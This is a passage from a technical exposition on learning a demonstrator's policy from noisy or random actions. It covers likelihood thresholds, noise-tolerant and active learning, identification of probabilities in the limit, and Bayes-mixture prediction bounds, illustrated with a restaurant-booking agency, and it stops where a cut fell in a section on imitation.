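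With more candidate policies, there are more false ones that could outperform the true policy by chance. If there are $N$ policies, the probability that at least one false policy ever beats the true one by a factor of $c$ is less than $N/c$. For the agency's 531,441 candidates, a 1% risk requires a factor of about 53 million, or just under 26 bits. Rejecting a false policy that assigns probability 1/3 where the true policy assigns 2/3 on a single question then takes about 78 answers to that question instead of 30.

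For an infinite class, the bound $N/c$ is useless, and a fixed threshold can fail with certainty. Suppose the demonstrator answers a question by tossing a fair coin. The class contains her policy and, for every finite string of answers, a policy that gives exactly those answers and then tosses a coin. After ten answers, one of these policies has predicted all ten with probability 1, so its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the true policy. A learner with a threshold of 10 bits therefore always discards the true policy at this point. Each of the 1,024 rivals that fix exactly ten answers has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the demonstrator, which is within the limit set by Ville's inequality, but together they cover every possible string, so one of them always matches.

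Prior weights solve this problem. The 1,024 policies that match strings of length ten have to share a total prior weight of at most 1, so on average each has a weight of at most 1/1,024, which cancels the lucky one's advantage. Cohen and colleagues turn the idea into a bound that holds for every countable class. If the true policy has prior weight $w(\pi)$, one divided by its posterior weight is

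$$\frac{1}{w(\pi \mid h)} = \sum_{\pi'} \frac{w(\pi')}{w(\pi)} \cdot \frac{P(h \mid \pi')}{P(h \mid \pi)},$$

where the sum includes $\pi$ itself. This is a weighted sum of likelihood ratios whose expected values never increase, and it starts at $1/w(\pi)$. By the same argument as before, the true policy's posterior weight ever falls to $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha/w(\pi)$. In their simulation all the candidates start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$, so the bound is about 1 in 190 million.

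No single cutoff $\alpha$ works for every policy in an infinite class, because at most $1/\alpha$ policies can have a prior weight of $\alpha$ or more, and the rest start below the cutoff. A learner could instead discard a policy when its posterior weight falls to a small fraction $\delta$ of its prior weight. It would then discard the true policy with probability at most $\delta$, whichever policy that is.

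### Counting disagreements

The learner can also handle slips without assigning probabilities to actions. Angluin and Laird propose choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. In their model, a source draws situations independently from a fixed distribution, labels each one yes or no according to an unknown rule, and then reverses each label independently with probability $\eta < 1/2$.

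Suppose a candidate rule differs from the true one in a fraction $d$ of situations. It disagrees with an example if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the examples on average, and every other rule disagrees with more. For the demonstrator who slips 1% of the time, the true rule will disagree with about 10 of 1,000 bookings, and a rule that differs from it on 5% of evenings will disagree with about 59, so elimination would almost certainly discard both.

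To find out how many examples are enough, Angluin and Laird assume that the learner knows an upper bound $\eta_b < 1/2$ on the error rate. A rule that differs from the truth in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations then has a disagreement rate at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta_b)$ higher. The learner needs enough examples for the observed rates to come within half this gap of their expected values. With $N$ rules,

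$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to choose a rule with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Angluin and Laird illustrate the two kinds of tolerance with customs officials who want to recognise smugglers correctly 80% of the time and to be 98% sure that a trainee's rule is that good. With 1,000 candidate rules and no errors in the training data, 55 travellers are enough. With an error rate of up to 10%, the formula gives 900, and with up to 40% it gives about 14,400. Most of the increase from 55 to 900 comes from the formula itself, which gives 576 even when $\eta_b$ is zero. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* improves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and extends the method to some infinite classes. It replaces the number of rules with the class's VC dimension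 $d$, the largest number of situations that its rules can label in every possible way. If the error rate is $1/2 - \Delta$, about $d/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

These guarantees depend on the errors being random. Angluin and Laird report a result by Kearns and Li that, for a very wide range of classes, no learner can achieve error $\varepsilon$ if an adversary can corrupt a fraction $\varepsilon$ or more of the examples. Knowing the upper bound $\eta_b$ matters less, since the learner can estimate the error rate knowing only that it is below 1/2. Computation can be a serious obstacle, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general.

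Counting disagreements also recovers only a deterministic rule. If one demonstrator answers yes two times in three and another nine times in ten, the rule "always yes" has the fewest disagreements with both, so the learner has to use likelihoods to tell them apart. When every hypothesis has the same error rate $\eta < 1/2$, minimizing disagreements and maximizing likelihood select the same rule, because a rule with $F$ disagreements in $m$ examples has likelihood $\eta^F(1-\eta)^{m-F}$, which is largest when $F$ is smallest.

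### Asking the demonstrator questions

A learner that can choose which situations to ask the demonstrator about may need far fewer answers. Suppose she books a starred restaurant whenever a client's budget exceeds some threshold, and there are 1,024 candidate thresholds. If she never makes a mistake, the learner can find the right one with ten questions by choosing budgets so that each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. But if each answer is independently wrong with probability 0.1, all ten are right with probability only 0.35, and any wrong answer eliminates the true threshold.

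*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies two repairs. One is to ask each question $R$ times, take the majority answer, then eliminate as usual. If the search would need $n_0$ questions when every answer is correct, the version with repeated questions succeeds with probability at least $1 - n_0 e^{-R(1/2-\eta)^2}$. By this bound, finding the budget threshold with 99% confidence takes 44 repetitions of each question, or 440 answers in all.

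Nowak's other repair keeps all the hypotheses and reweights them. After each answer, the learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that agrees with the answer by $1-\beta$ and the weight of each that disagrees by $\beta$, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then asks about a situation that splits the total weight as evenly as possible. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this way of choosing questions to Horstein's work on sending a number over a noisy channel, where each transmitted bit indicates whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current posterior distribution.

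The constant $\beta$ has to be less than 1/2 but greater than the true error rate, so that the learner reacts less strongly to each answer than it would if it knew the rate. Consider a hypothesis that gives the wrong answer to the current question. The ratio of its weight to the true hypothesis's weight is multiplied, on average, by

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)}{1-\beta} + \frac{\eta(1-\beta)}{\beta}.$$

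If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this is 0.6, so the truth gains on average. If the learner is overconfident and sets $\beta = 0.01$, the value rises to about 9.9, because the rare wrong answers now count heavily against the truth. The condition on $\beta$ thus plays the same role as the requirement in Ville's inequality that the expected factor be at most 1.

Nowak's faster guarantee also requires that a chain of questions connect any two questions, with each step changing the answer of only one hypothesis. Budgets satisfy this because raising the budget past one candidate threshold changes only that candidate's answer. When two neighbouring questions would split the weights very unevenly in opposite directions, the learner must choose between them at random. With $N$ hypotheses, the probability that the heaviest one is wrong after $n$ questions is then at most $Ne^{-\lambda n}$, where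 $\lambda$ depends on the error rate, on $\beta$ and on how evenly questions can divide the hypotheses. In the budget example with $\beta = 0.25$, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 116 answers are enough for 99% confidence.

A lower bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) suggests that this figure is still generous. When the number of candidates $N$ is large, the average number of answers any method needs is at least about $(1-\delta)\log_2 N$ divided by the information in one answer, plus a smaller term for the required confidence $1-\delta$. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, so the bound is roughly 24 answers for 1,024 candidates.

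Reweighting still eliminates a true hypothesis if it assigns probability zero to an error the demonstrator makes. If a client always wants a starred restaurant and the demonstrator once ticks the wrong box, Bayes' rule gives "always yes" a weight of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Nowak's update avoids this because $\beta$ is positive, so even a hypothesis that has been wrong many times can regain weight.

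Nowak also offers some protection when no hypothesis in the class is correct. The learner uses a third of its questions for the search and another third on situations drawn at random from the distribution on which it should perform well. This gives it two candidate rules, the one from the search and the one that disagrees with the fewest answers to the random questions. It uses the remaining questions on situations where the two rules differ and keeps the rule that makes fewer mistakes there. With $n$ questions in all, its expected error is at most $\sqrt{3/n}$ above that of the better candidate.

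### Errors that repeat

Asking again helps only if the demonstrator's errors are independent. If she wrongly believes a client hates seafood, she will give the same wrong answer every time. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls such errors persistent and notes that Nowak's guarantees do not cover them.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) handles persistent errors by making them part of the hypothesis. Suppose there are 20 questions and the learner knows the demonstrator will answer exactly one of them wrongly. The learner replaces each policy with 20 copies, reversing a different answer in each. Every copy is deterministic, so the learner can safely eliminate it at the first mismatch. It stops when all surviving copies belong to the same policy. If every pair of policies differs on at least three questions, the complete set of answers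 always identifies the policy, because reversing one answer in each still leaves a difference between them.

The learner now has to choose its questions differently, because ordinary binary search tries to eliminate as many copies as possible, including copies of the same policy that it need not tell apart. Golovin and colleagues give an example with $n$ equally likely hypotheses in two groups, where one group contains only the last hypothesis. Test $i$ reveals whether hypothesis $i$ is true. The last test settles which group contains the truth, but binary search may run the tests in order and need about $n/2$ of them on average. Their algorithm considers only pairs of hypotheses from different groups, weights each pair by the product of its two prior probabilities, and chooses the test expected to break up the most total weight per unit of cost. Its expected cost is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})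 + 1$ times the lowest possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability.

They also simulated people who chose between gambles according to one of four economic theories, using a softmax rule. Binary search identified the right theory less often than choosing questions at random. A fast approximation to their algorithm did best when the theories' parameters were known, but choosing the question with the greatest expected information did slightly better when the parameters were uncertain.

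With errors of this kind, two policies can produce the same answers to every available question, so the learner cannot identify the true one. For such cases, Golovin and colleagues change the goal so that the learner stops once it knows which decision it would make after asking every question, even if several policies still fit the answers.

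## Which random policies can be identified exactly

A learner that may return to a hypothesis it has dropped can identify the demonstrator's probability of a yes even if every fraction between 0 and 1 is a candidate. Vitányi and Chater (2017) give a simple method in *Identification of Probabilities*. It suits a demonstrator who keeps returning to one state and draws her action independently from the same distribution on each visit.

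### Settling on one distribution from a list

The learner has a list $q_1, q_2, q_3, \ldots$ of distributions that includes the demonstrator's own distribution $p$. After $n$ visits, it computes the fraction on which the demonstrator took each action. It then guesses the first distribution among $q_1, \ldots, q_n$ whose probabilities all lie within $\sqrt{(\ln n)/n}$ of the observed fractions. It checks the list afresh at the next visit, so a distribution that failed once can pass later. If there are infinitely many possible actions, the learner checks only the actions it has seen and enough others to cover nearly all of the candidate's probability.

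Suppose the demonstrator answers yes with probability 3/5, and the list is 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and so on through all the fractions. One plausible record gives these guesses:

| Answers | Yeses | Fraction | Tolerance | Which of the first nine pass | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.480 | all but 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 58 | 0.580 | 0.215 | 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 2/5, 3/5 | 1/2 |
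| 1,000 | 607 | 0.607 | 0.083 | 2/3, 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 10,000 | 5,968 | 0.597 | 0.030 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

After 10,000 answers, 4/7 and 5/8 also pass, as do many other fractions, but they all come later in the list.

Every false distribution eventually fails permanently. If $q$ is false, it gives some action the wrong probability. By the strong law of large numbers, the observed fraction of that action tends to its true probability with probability one. Since the tolerance shrinks to zero, $q$ lies outside it from some point on. Only finitely many distributions come before $p$ in the list, so after some step all of them have failed permanently.

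The true distribution must also keep passing, and the strong law alone does not guarantee this, because it sets no speed for the convergence. The observed fraction typically misses the true probability by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and occasionally by more. A tolerance of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$ would shut out the truth again and again. The extra factor $\sqrt{\ln n}$ prevents this. For a yes-or-no question, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the truth fails at step $n$ at no more than

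$$2e^{-2n \cdot (\ln n)/n} = \frac{2}{n^2}.$$

These probabilities have a finite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, the truth fails only finitely often and the guess settles on it. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) applies the same lemma to learners that randomise their own guesses to protect privacy. Such a learner may guess wrongly at any step, but it still settles if the probabilities of a wrong guess have a finite sum.

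In the example, of the candidates that come before 3/5, the closest to it is 2/3. Once the learner has 8,100 answers, the tolerance is less than half the gap between the two, so they cannot both pass. The probability that 3/5 fails at any later step is less than 1 in 4,000. The learner cannot use this calculation to tell when it has finished, because 8,100 depends on the true value. If the true value were 601/1,000, the learner would probably still be guessing 3/5 after 8,100 answers.

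For a policy that depends on finitely many states, the learner can run the method separately in each state. The next answer in a given state has the same distribution whatever happened before, so the answers in that state are independent draws even if the clients react to them. This works as long as every state keeps recurring. Vitányi and Chater extend their result to ergodic Markov chains, which keep returning to every state with stable long-run frequencies.

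The method needs a list of candidates that includes the true probability. If the true value is missing, every candidate eventually fails and the method keeps moving to later ones. Without a list, the learner can still use the observed fraction as its estimate, which converges to the true probability. But the estimate may never be exactly right, and it never is if the true probability is irrational. No rule can identify every probability between 0 and 1. There are only countably many finite records, so a learner can make only countably many different guesses, and these leave out nearly all probabilities.

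### What a program can identify

Vitányi and Chater want the learner to be a program, so a program must also produce the list. In an earlier draft, *Identification of Probabilities of Languages* (2012), they claimed to identify every computable distribution with a finite mean. But no program can list all the computable coin biases and nothing else, by the same kind of argument that rules out a list of all the policies that always produce an answer. In the draft, they started from a larger list, which a program can produce, of functions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1, and then tried to pick out those that add up to exactly 1.

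Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, disproved the claim by showing that no algorithm can identify every computable coin bias, even if it only has to succeed with 1% probability for each one.

Their proof is by contradiction and starts from an algorithm that succeeds with probability at least $\delta$ for every computable bias. An error is detectable if a computation would eventually expose it. For some $N$ and some small interval of biases, the probability of a detectable error after step $N$ never exceeds some number $q$. Inside the interval, one can construct a computable bias $b$ for which the probability of such errors stays at or above $p$, a number only slightly less than $q$, however late one starts looking. The algorithm also succeeds for $b$ with probability at least $\delta$, and after some long record these successes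 involve only finitely many guesses. Some bias $b'$ differs from all those guesses but is so close to $b$ that records of this length have almost the same probabilities. The guesses that were right for $b$ are wrong for $b'$, so the error probability for $b'$ is at least about $p + \delta$, which exceeds $q$ and gives the contradiction.

The 2017 paper therefore requires the true distribution to be computed by a program from a restricted set. Every program in the set computes a distribution, and another program must be able to list either the set's members or everything outside it. In the second case, the learner crosses non-members off its list of programs as they appear, so every initial stretch of the list is eventually correct. The set of all rational biases meets this requirement, as does the set of stochastic grammars with rational probabilities that linguists use to model which sentences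 people produce.

*Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications* (Barmpalias, Fang and Stephan, 2018) shows that a program can learn a class of computable biases from random coin tosses exactly when a program can learn the same class from the binary digits of each bias. The randomness of the tosses therefore doesn't make a learnable class unlearnable. The paper proves the same equivalence for other families of distributions in which no sequence is random for two members. Gold showed that no program can learn every computable sequence, and it follows that no program can learn every computable bias from tosses. Another classical result that carries over is that programs can learn each of two classes of biases separately even though no program can learn their union.

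Barmpalias and Stephan (2018), in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit*, asked how much extra computing power a learner needs to learn all computable distributions over infinite sequences. A learner that can consult an uncomputable source of information can do this if and only if the source lets it compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. Learning all computable deterministic sequences requires the same power.

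Ordinary programs can meet weaker standards. Barmpalias and Stephan present one that outputs a single correct description infinitely often and each other guess only finitely many times. Bienvenu and colleagues present another that may keep changing its guess, but from some point on guesses only distributions for which the observed sequence is random.

### When two policies leave different runs

If a policy depends on the whole history, the demonstrator may never face the same choice twice, so there may be no frequencies to compare. The learner has to compare whole runs. Fix the environment, so that each policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution $P_\pi$ over infinite runs. Two distributions are mutually singular if some set of runs has probability one under one of them and probability zero under the other. Yes-probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are an example, because the long-run fraction of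 yeses separates them. With computability set aside, there is an exact criterion for countable classes: *identification with probability one is possible exactly when every two policies in the class give mutually singular distributions.*

To see why singularity is necessary, suppose a learner identifies both $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let $S$ be the set of runs on which its guesses settle on $\pi$, and $S'$ the set on which they settle on $\pi'$. Then $S$ has probability one under $\pi$, and $S'$ has probability one under $\pi'$. Since the two sets are disjoint, $S$ has probability zero under $\pi'$.

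Singularity is also sufficient, by a consistency theorem of Joseph Doob. The learner gives each policy a positive prior weight and always guesses the policy with the greatest posterior weight. Let $\pi$ be the true policy, and let $M$ be the mixture of all its rivals, weighted in proportion to their priors. For each rival, some set of runs has probability one under $\pi$ and zero under that rival. The intersection of these sets has probability one under $\pi$, because there are only countably many of them, and probability zero under $M$.

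For large enough $n$, a condition on the first $n$ steps can approximate any given set of runs as closely as we like. So for some $n$, a set $E$ of records of length $n$ has probability at least $1 - 10^{-8}$ under $\pi$ and at most $10^{-8}$ under $M$. Let $L$ be the probability of the record under $M$ divided by its probability under $\pi$.

- Records in $E$ with $L \ge 10^{-4}$ are at most $10^4$ times as probable under $\pi$ as under $M$. Their total probability under $\pi$ is therefore at most $10^{-4}$.
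- If $L$ is below $10^{-4}$ at step $n$, Ville's inequality applies from there on. The probability that $L$ ever climbs back to $10^{-2}$, a hundredfold rise, is at most 1/100.

So with probability about 99%, $L$ stays below 1/100 from step $n$ on. Replacing $10^{-8}$ with a small enough number makes the bound on $L$ as close to zero, and the probability as close to one, as we like. Therefore $L$ tends to zero with probability one, so the posterior weight of $\pi$ tends to 1 and the guess settles.

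The environment's factor cancels from $L$, so we can run this learner without knowing the environment. It succeeds in every environment that makes the policies' distributions mutually singular, provided the policy class is countable. Without countability, mutual singularity is not enough. For example, any two different coin biases give mutually singular distributions, but no learner can identify every bias between 0 and 1.

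Like fixed thresholds, the criterion fails for the class containing the fair coin and policies that give a fixed string of answers before they start tossing a fair coin. If the fair coin happens to produce one of these strings, no later answers can distinguish it from the policy that begins with that string, and prior weights cannot make up for the missing evidence.

Vitányi and Chater seek a weaker result when the data are dependent. Their algorithm settles on a distribution for which the record is typical, meaning that it passes every computable test of randomness for that distribution, though another distribution may have produced it. Suppose one demonstrator always books plain restaurants. Another tosses a coin once, in private, and then either books plain restaurants forever or switches to starred ones after a hundred dinners. An endless record of plain restaurants is typical of both.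 Barmpalias and colleagues point out that a learner can be sure of finding the true distribution only if no sequence is typical of two distributions in the class.

### Differences that fade

Two policies can differ on nearly every evening and still fail the criterion. Suppose a steady demonstrator books a starred restaurant with probability 1/2 every evening. Two others do the same for the first four evenings. From evening 5 on, one books a starred restaurant with probability $1/2 + 1/t$ on evening $t$, and the other with probability $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{t}$. Starting at evening 5 keeps these probabilities below 1. The learner can distinguish the steady demonstrator from the $1/\sqrt{t}$ demonstrator with probability one, but not from the $1/t$ demonstrator.

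A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani settles such cases. Suppose that each of two policies chooses independently every evening, with probabilities $\pi_t(a)$ and $\pi'_t(a)$ on evening $t$. Their affinity on that evening is

$$\rho_t = \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_t(a)\,\pi'_t(a)},$$

which is 1 if the two distributions are the same and less than 1 otherwise. Let $R_n$ be the product of the first $n$ affinities. The theorem implies that the policies give mutually singular distributions exactly when $R_n$ tends to zero.

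$R_n$ equals the sum of $\sqrt{P(h)P'(h)}$ over all records $h$ of length $n$, where $P$ and $P'$ are the probabilities under $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Suppose the learner guesses the policy that makes the record more probable. If $\pi$ is the true policy, the learner errs only on records with $P'(h) \ge P(h)$. For these records, $P(h)$ is at most $\sqrt{P(h)P'(h)}$, so the probability of an error is at most $R_n$. The same bound holds if $\pi'$ is the true policy. If $R_n$ tends to zero, both error probabilities therefore tend to zero as well.

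Now suppose that some rule for guessing errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under each policy. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separately to the records on which the rule guesses $\pi$ and those on which it guesses $\pi'$ gives $R_n \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. So if $R_n$ never falls below a positive number $R$, every rule errs with probability at least $R^2/4$ under at least one of the policies, however long the record.

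When one policy is a fair coin and the other has probability $1/2 + d_t$, the affinity is

$$\rho_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{1+2d_t} + \sqrt{1-2d_t}\right) \approx 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d_t^2.$$

The product tends to zero exactly when the sum of the squares $d_t^2$ is infinite. For $d_t = 1/t$, the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite and $R_n$ never falls below 0.89, so one of the two error probabilities is always at least 0.19. For $d_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of $1/t$ is infinite and $R_n$ shrinks roughly like $1.67/\sqrt{n}$. After about 28,000 evenings, both error probabilities are below 1%.

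Counting starred dinners would not be enough to identify the $1/\sqrt{t}$ demonstrator. After $n$ evenings, her expected total exceeds the steady demonstrator's by about $2\sqrt{n}$, and each total has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/2$. The gap stays near four standard deviations, so a cut-off halfway between the two expected totals would be wrong about 2% of the time, however large $n$ is. The likelihood ratio works because it gives more weight to early evenings, when the policies differ most.

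### Which situations come back

Suppose two policies differ only at a client's first dinner, where one books a starred restaurant with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. That booking sets the likelihood ratio to 2 or 1/2, and later bookings don't change it. A learner that guesses the likelier policy is therefore wrong a third of the time, however many bookings it observes.

Any complete history occurs at most once in a run. If a class lets the demonstrator's probabilities at one history vary independently of the rest, it contains pairs of policies like these two. Identification is possible only when a difference between two policies keeps affecting the choices the learner sees. Policies that depend only on a state have this property if every state recurs infinitely often with probability one. Any two of them differ in some state, and each return to that state multiplies the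 affinity by the same number below 1. The learner can then identify the true policy in any countable class, even if there are infinitely many states.

A policy can also depend on arbitrarily much of the past and remain identifiable. Bienvenu and colleagues give an example that can be adapted to the agency. The demonstrator starts with a starred restaurant. After $k$ plain dinners in a row, she books another starred one with probability $p/(k+1)$. This probability falls during a long run of plain dinners, but slowly enough that a starred dinner always comes eventually, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ is infinite. Right after each starred dinner, she books another with probability $p$, so the learner can recover $p$ from how often one starred dinner immediately follows another. If the probability were $p/(k+1)^2$ instead, with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, she would eventually stop booking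 starred restaurants. The learner would then have only finitely many starred dinners to learn from and could not identify $p$.

The environment often determines which situations recur. Suppose two policies differ only in how they answer one question about client 3: one says yes with probability 1/3, the other with probability 2/3. The demonstrator answers this question at every call. If the client quits after each call with probability 1/10, the learner sees ten answers on average. The overall affinity of the two policies is then about 0.62, so by the inequality above, every learner errs with probability at least 9% under one of them. If the client never quits, the two policies are identifiable.

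A learner may still be able to identify a policy when the client calls less and less often. If the client calls with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, independently of the past, he will call infinitely often with probability one, but the learner should expect only about 14 calls in the first million steps.

### Learning the support from random draws

When the learner has to identify only the support, the problem is Gold's text problem with randomly drawn examples. Random draws can make many more classes learnable, but only if the learner has some information about the probabilities.

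Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, assume that the learner can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. They show that such a learner can identify, with probability one, any family of languages for which a program can list procedures that decide membership. These families include many that no learner can identify from every text.

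Such knowledge helps in the example of the client who hates at most one restaurant. Suppose the restaurants are numbered, and the learner knows that the demonstrator names restaurant $i$ with probability at least $2^{-i}$ each time unless the client hates it. If he does not hate it, the probability that it is still missing after $n$ recommendations is at most $(1-2^{-i})^n$. The learner checks restaurants 1 to $m$, where $m$ is the largest number for which these bounds add up to at most $1/n^2$. If any of these restaurants is missing, the learner guesses that the client hates the first missing one. Otherwise it guesses that he hates none.

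After 1,000 recommendations the learner checks six restaurants, and after a million it checks fifteen. The number grows without limit, so the learner eventually checks the hated restaurant if there is one. At step $n$, the probability that an acceptable restaurant is missing from those checked is at most $1/n^2$. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, this happens only finitely often, so the learner's guess is eventually correct and stays correct.

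Without such bounds, the learner cannot tell a hated restaurant from a rarely mentioned one. *On the Limits of Language Generation (2024)* attributes the general result to a 1988 report by Dana Angluin: if no learner can identify a class from every text, none can identify it from independent random examples either, when the distribution can be any whose support is the target. Every learner fails with probability at least 1/3 for some target and distribution in such a class, even if a program can compute the distribution.

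The proof for the restaurants resembles Gold's. It starts with a demonstrator who names every restaurant except number 10. After some number $n_1$ of recommendations, a successful learner must very probably guess that the client hates number 10. The proof then changes the demonstrator so that she does name number 10, but so rarely that it will probably not come up in the first $n_1$ recommendations. She also stops naming another restaurant, so far down the list that it would probably not have come up by then either. The learner will still very probably make the wrong guess at $n_1$, and at some later step $n_2$ it must very probably guess that the client hates the other restaurant. Repeating this forever, with smaller and smaller changes, produces a fixed distribution under which she names every restaurant, yet the learner has a high probability of being wrong at each of infinitely many steps.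 It therefore has a positive probability of being wrong infinitely often.

Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, show that a family that a program can list is learnable with probability above 1/2 under every distribution exactly when it is learnable from all texts, so tolerating a moderate risk of failure does not make more of these families learnable. *Learning from Random Text* (Rossmanith, 1999) shows that a learner can identify all the sets that programs can list if the stochastic model is fixed and known, but that learning stays close to Gold's model if the learner must succeed for every distribution of independent examples.

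Allowing more guesses helps somewhat. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, let the learner make several guesses at each step and require only that one be right from some point on. Two guesses are enough for the client who hates at most one restaurant. One guess is always that he hates none, and the other is that he hates the first restaurant not yet named. Two guesses are not enough if he may hate up to two restaurants.

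Identifying a whole policy can be easier than identifying its support alone. If the learner has a list of complete distributions that includes the demonstrator's, Vitányi and Chater's method finds the right one, and therefore its support. If the learner has only a list of possible supports, it must allow for uncountably many distributions on each. Vitányi and Chater conclude that there is no logical obstacle to learning, from positive examples alone, that a language forbids certain sentences. This conclusion depends on the learner's list containing the exact distribution of the sentences it hears.

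## Predicting a demonstrator without identifying the policy

A learner that cannot identify the demonstrator's policy may still predict the probabilities of her actions almost perfectly. The steady demonstrator books a starred restaurant with probability 1/2 every evening, while the other does so with probability $1/2 + 1/t$ from evening 5 on. No learner can reliably tell them apart, because the difference shrinks too fast, and a learner that starts with equal weights on the two policies will keep some weight on both forever. But any prediction between $1/2$ and $1/2 + 1/t$ is wrong by at most $1/t$ on evening $t$, whichever policy is true.

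### Averaging over the candidates

Such a learner can predict with a Bayes mixture, which averages the candidates' probabilities according to their posterior weights:

$$\xi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

With equal prior weights on the candidate yes-probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the five answers in the first section favour 2/3 by two to one. The mixture probability that the next answer is yes is therefore $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13 = 5/9$.

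The mixture's total error over an endless record has a finite bound, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let $\pi^d$ be the demonstrator's policy and $w$ its prior weight. If we multiply the probabilities that the mixture gave to each action she took, the posterior weights telescope and leave the prior-weighted sum $\sum_\pi w(\pi)A(h,\pi)$, where $A(h,\pi)$ is the agent's factor from the first section. One term of this sum is $w\,A(h,\pi^d)$, so the sum is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

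$$\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi^d(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\xi(a_t \mid h_{<t})} = \ln\frac{A(h,\pi^d)}{\sum_\pi w(\pi)A(h,\pi)} \le \ln\frac1w.$$

The expected value of each term on the left, given the history so far, is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the demonstrator's action probabilities from the mixture's. Relative entropy is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between two distributions. Therefore

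$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\sum_a\bigl(\pi^d(a \mid h_{<t})-\xi(a \mid h_{<t})\bigr)^2 \le \ln\frac1w.$$

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) credits this bound to Ray Solomonoff, who found it in 1978. The bound needs no assumption about how the environment behaves, and the policies in the class may depend on the whole history.

For the candidates 1/3 and 2/3, the bound is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. When the true policy leads by $k$ bits, the false policy has weight $1/(1+2^k)$, and the squared error is $\tfrac29/(1+2^k)^2$. Multiplying this error by the expected number of times each lead occurs and summing over $k$ gives the exact total, 0.68, which is close to the bound. For the agency's 531,441 equally weighted candidates, the bound is only 13.2.

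The mixture's probability for at least one action is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than about 1,320 steps on average, however long the demonstrator works. The learner cannot tell from the bound when those steps will come, because candidates may agree for years and then disagree about a new situation. The bound covers only the histories that occur, but at each of them it covers every available action, including those the demonstrator did not take.

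### Following only the most probable policy

Averaging over half a million policies takes a lot of computation, so a learner may prefer to predict with only the policy that has the greatest posterior weight. Poland and Hutter observe that much of machine learning does approximately this, since practitioners typically fit one model, with a penalty for complexity, and predict with it. They prove that the predictions still converge to the truth with probability one, but their bound on the total expected squared error is $21/w$ instead of $\ln(1/w)$. For the agency, the bound is about 11 million instead of 13.2.

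Predicting with the single most probable policy can produce much more error than predicting with the mixture. Take the earlier policies that start the starred dinners at dinner $j$, now with $j$ from 1 to 999, and add a thousandth policy, the true one, that always books plain restaurants. All have almost the same prior weight, with slightly more on those that start the starred dinners earlier. At each of the first 999 dinners, the most probable surviving policy is the one that starts the starred dinners that night, so a learner using it predicts a starred restaurant with certainty and is wrong. Each mistake has a squared error of 2, for a total of 1,998. The mixture spreads its weight over all the surviving policies, so it gives the starred restaurant a probability of about 1/1,000 at the first dinner, 1/999 at the second, and so on. Its total squared error is less than 1.3.

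Poland and Hutter use a similar example to show that no bound of a smaller order than $1/w$ is possible. They also show that the problem can arise with stochastic policies. In their second example, the true coin is fair and its $N$ rivals have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With equal weights on all the coins, the total squared error in the probability of heads is at least $(N-4)/84$, which again grows in proportion to $1/w$. They consider this case tolerable because the error at step $n$ falls roughly like $1/n$, whereas with the deterministic policies it stays large for about $1/w$ steps.

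Predicting with a single policy can also rule out actions too early. If the candidates are a fair coin and "always yes", with equal prior weights, then after one "yes" the most probable policy is "always yes", and the learner gives "no" a probability of zero. If the demonstrator is in fact the fair coin, the true probability of "no" is 1/2. The squared error at this step is then 1/2, but the relative entropy is infinite.

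### From predicting to acting

These bounds assume that the demonstrator chooses every action. If the learner takes over some of her work, its choices affect which situations come up but give it no evidence about her policy. Sampling actions from the mixture would also be risky, because the mixture gives some probability to actions she would never take but the learner has not yet ruled out. If one of them makes a client quit, the learner cannot undo it. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier formal results on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

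Their imitator can instead ask the demonstrator to choose. At each step it does the following.

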